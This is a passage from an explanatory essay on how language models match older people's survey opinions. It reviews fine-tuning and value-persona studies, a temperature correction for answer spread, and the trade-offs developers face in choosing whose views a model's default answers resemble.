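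However, the models had already been trained on every question used to test the new combinations, because the 10,700 training examples cover all 214 questions for each of the 50 groups. On 49 of the questions, all the groups had the same most common answer. A model could therefore improve a good deal by learning what Singaporeans usually say, without learning anything about how their views differ by age.

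Tan and colleagues also report that training widened the disparities between groups when they measured how far off the answers were. Part of that increase may come from how they calculate disparities, which they express relative to the size of the errors.

| | Error for young people | Error for old people | Difference | Difference as a share of the larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% |
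| After training | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 33% |

Both groups gain equally, so the absolute difference between them stays the same, but the relative disparity grows. After this training, an older user would be better off but still worse served than a younger one.

In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make a more optimistic claim about older people. They trained three small open models on about 44,000 interview dialogues and 411,000 survey records from the United States, Europe and China, then on specific tasks such as predicting a person's answers from their age, education and income. They report especially large gains for people aged 76 and over, rural people and those on low incomes.

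Very few old people can have contributed to that finding. Of the 6,043 records that Lin and colleagues describe for the questionnaire task, 12 come from people aged 76 and over, 21 from people aged 66 to 75, and two thirds from people aged 35 or younger. Training data meant to correct a skew can therefore have the same skew.

On questions from the General Social Survey, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.6% to 51.4%, but some of this gain probably came from learning how to fill in the questionnaire. Random guessing would score far higher than 1.6%, so the model was probably failing to reply in the required form before training.

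### Describing values instead of ages

An identity prompt containing only "aged 65 or over" leaves the model to infer the person's beliefs. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) instead supplied beliefs taken from real people. They turned each person's answers to a few World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as religion and authority, into a short description. A model then answered other survey questions as that person, and averaging the answers over many people from a country gave a prediction for that country.

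The researchers tested 12 models on 10 countries. Descriptions of a person's values usually gave more accurate averages than descriptions of demographics such as age, gender and education. The gains were largest in countries that models otherwise match poorly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality improved the results a lot for demographic descriptions but only a little for descriptions of values, which suggests that the values already conveyed most of what nationality would have.

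To imitate older people this way, a researcher would sample real 70-year-olds' answers to survey questions about values, and would not need to tell the model their age. The model would then have no reason to fall back on a stereotype of old people, and the differences among 70-year-olds would come from the survey. Abels and colleagues report their results by country, though, so the gain for age groups is a reasonable guess. The method also uses some of a person's survey answers to predict others, so it is more useful to pollsters than to a chatbot company that knows nothing about its users' values.

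The models' answers were still much less varied than people's. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, T, which evens out the probabilities, but this also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for that with the formula

new probability of option k ∝ (old probability of option k)^(1/T) × e^(β × k)

where k is the option's number and the new probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. They choose β so that the average answer stays where it was. The table applies this to an invented model with T set at 2.

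| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1.0% | 4.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% | 2.99 |
| After raising the temperature | 6.8% | 13.6% | 64.4% | 15.2% | 2.88 |
| After restoring the average | 4.5% | 11.1% | 65.3% | 19.1% | 2.99 |

A shift of 0.11 in the average matters when the groups being compared differ by only a few tenths of a point. For each question, the researchers used the value of T that worked best on all the other questions, and the corrected spreads came much closer to people's. The correction adds variety but no information about who holds the minority views, so it doesn't fix an error in the model's average for older people.

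### Matching the public

All these methods make a model better at answering as a specified kind of person. Most people who use a chatbot don't tell it their age, so its developers still have to decide whose views, if anyone's, its default answers should resemble.

One option is to correct models toward the whole population, so that each view appears as often as people hold it. This would give older people weight in proportion to their numbers and avoid what Santurkar and colleagues call caricature, such as text-davinci-003's near-total approval of Joe Biden. But no single set of answers can match everyone. Young and old Americans score 0.83 with each other on whether viewing pornography is wrong, so a model's scores with the two groups can't average more than 0.915 on that question.

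Matching a group's spread of answers also does little for one person asking one question. A model that matched the over-65s on pornography would call it wrong in most conversations and acceptable in a few, and each user would get one of these verdicts by chance. The model could instead describe how opinion divides. GPT-5.6 Terra's estimates of loneliness suggest that some models can do this fairly well, but a survey that counts only which option the model chooses would not measure this ability.

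Equal scores for all age groups would be a worse target, because a developer can reach it by making the model match young people less well. Text-davinci-003 is an example.

Santurkar and colleagues offer their measure as a way to find groups that a model represents badly, and warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimise. They argue that the right level of agreement depends on what people use the model for. They also leave open whether multiple-choice results carry over to conversation, which matters for any correction that developers judge by survey scores. Tan and colleagues found that the gains from their training carried over only partly when the models explained their answers in free text.

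Correcting for age alone could also make another skew worse. The models that Wightman and colleagues tested in Europe already favour educated and financially comfortable people. A company trying to please older users might recruit those who are easiest to reach online, who are likely to be better educated than most people their age. Its model would then score better with older people but favour privileged people even more. If the model already leaned toward older people's values, the correction would also increase its age skew.

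### Matching the person asking

A model could instead adapt to each user. Liu and colleagues give the main reasons to do this for older people. They suggest that a model with a young, tech-savvy outlook may alienate people less interested in new technology, and that one that ignores traditional beliefs may treat older people with less respect. They also worry that older adults, who tend to trust established organisations more, may be less prepared to spot false information from a source that seems credible, such as the model itself.

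A model can avoid these possible harms without sharing older people's values. A chatbot can respect a religious user without professing a religion. Copying older people's trust in institutions would not protect them from misinformation, and might encourage the trust that puts them at risk. A model that states its uncertainty and makes its claims easy to check would help them, and would be good for users of any age.

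Liu and colleagues warn against simply copying an age group's average. Older Americans get less of their news from social media than younger ones, but a significant share still use it, and a model that treated every older user as relying on the radio would be wrong about those people. They recommend that a model track how well a user understands the conversation, and explain more or avoid new words only when the user seems confused.

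This advice fits the European results, in which people from the same country with the same social traits still differed greatly in how well they matched the models. A user's own statements are a better guide than a birth date, just as Abels and colleagues found that descriptions of values worked better than demographic ones.

Santurkar and colleagues caution that models which adjust to a person's views could increase polarisation and create echo chambers. Older people face this risk as much as anyone else. A model that only ever agrees with a 70-year-old about immigration matches that person's views perfectly, but may leave them worse informed.

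### Leaving the skew alone

In some cases a poor match with a group's views may be better than a close one. Santurkar and colleagues point out that closer agreement is undesirable if it means matching racist views, and that a model that represented people perfectly would also reproduce their biases. The same problem arises with age. Older Americans are more likely than young ones to call homosexuality morally wrong, so a model adjusted to match older people's views on this would condemn gay people more often, including when the person asking was gay.

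This argument covers only views that harm other people, and many of the differences between old and young aren't of that kind. For example, neither side is obviously prejudiced in the disagreement over whether a doctor may help a dying patient end their life. On spanking children, the younger group is more opposed, so a developer who wanted to protect children would have reason to move a model toward the young on that question, whatever its overall lean.

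The argument also lets developers correct a skew when they dislike the result and call it harmless when they agree with it. The model would then end up with their own values, and the survey comparison would serve only to justify them. Leaving a model alone doesn't avoid this problem, because its answers already depend on choices about training text and raters. Having it refuse to answer doesn't avoid it either, because Santurkar and colleagues count a refusal as a kind of opinion. A developer who decides to keep a mismatch with older people on homosexuality can at least say so publicly and explain why, so that older users can dispute the reason.
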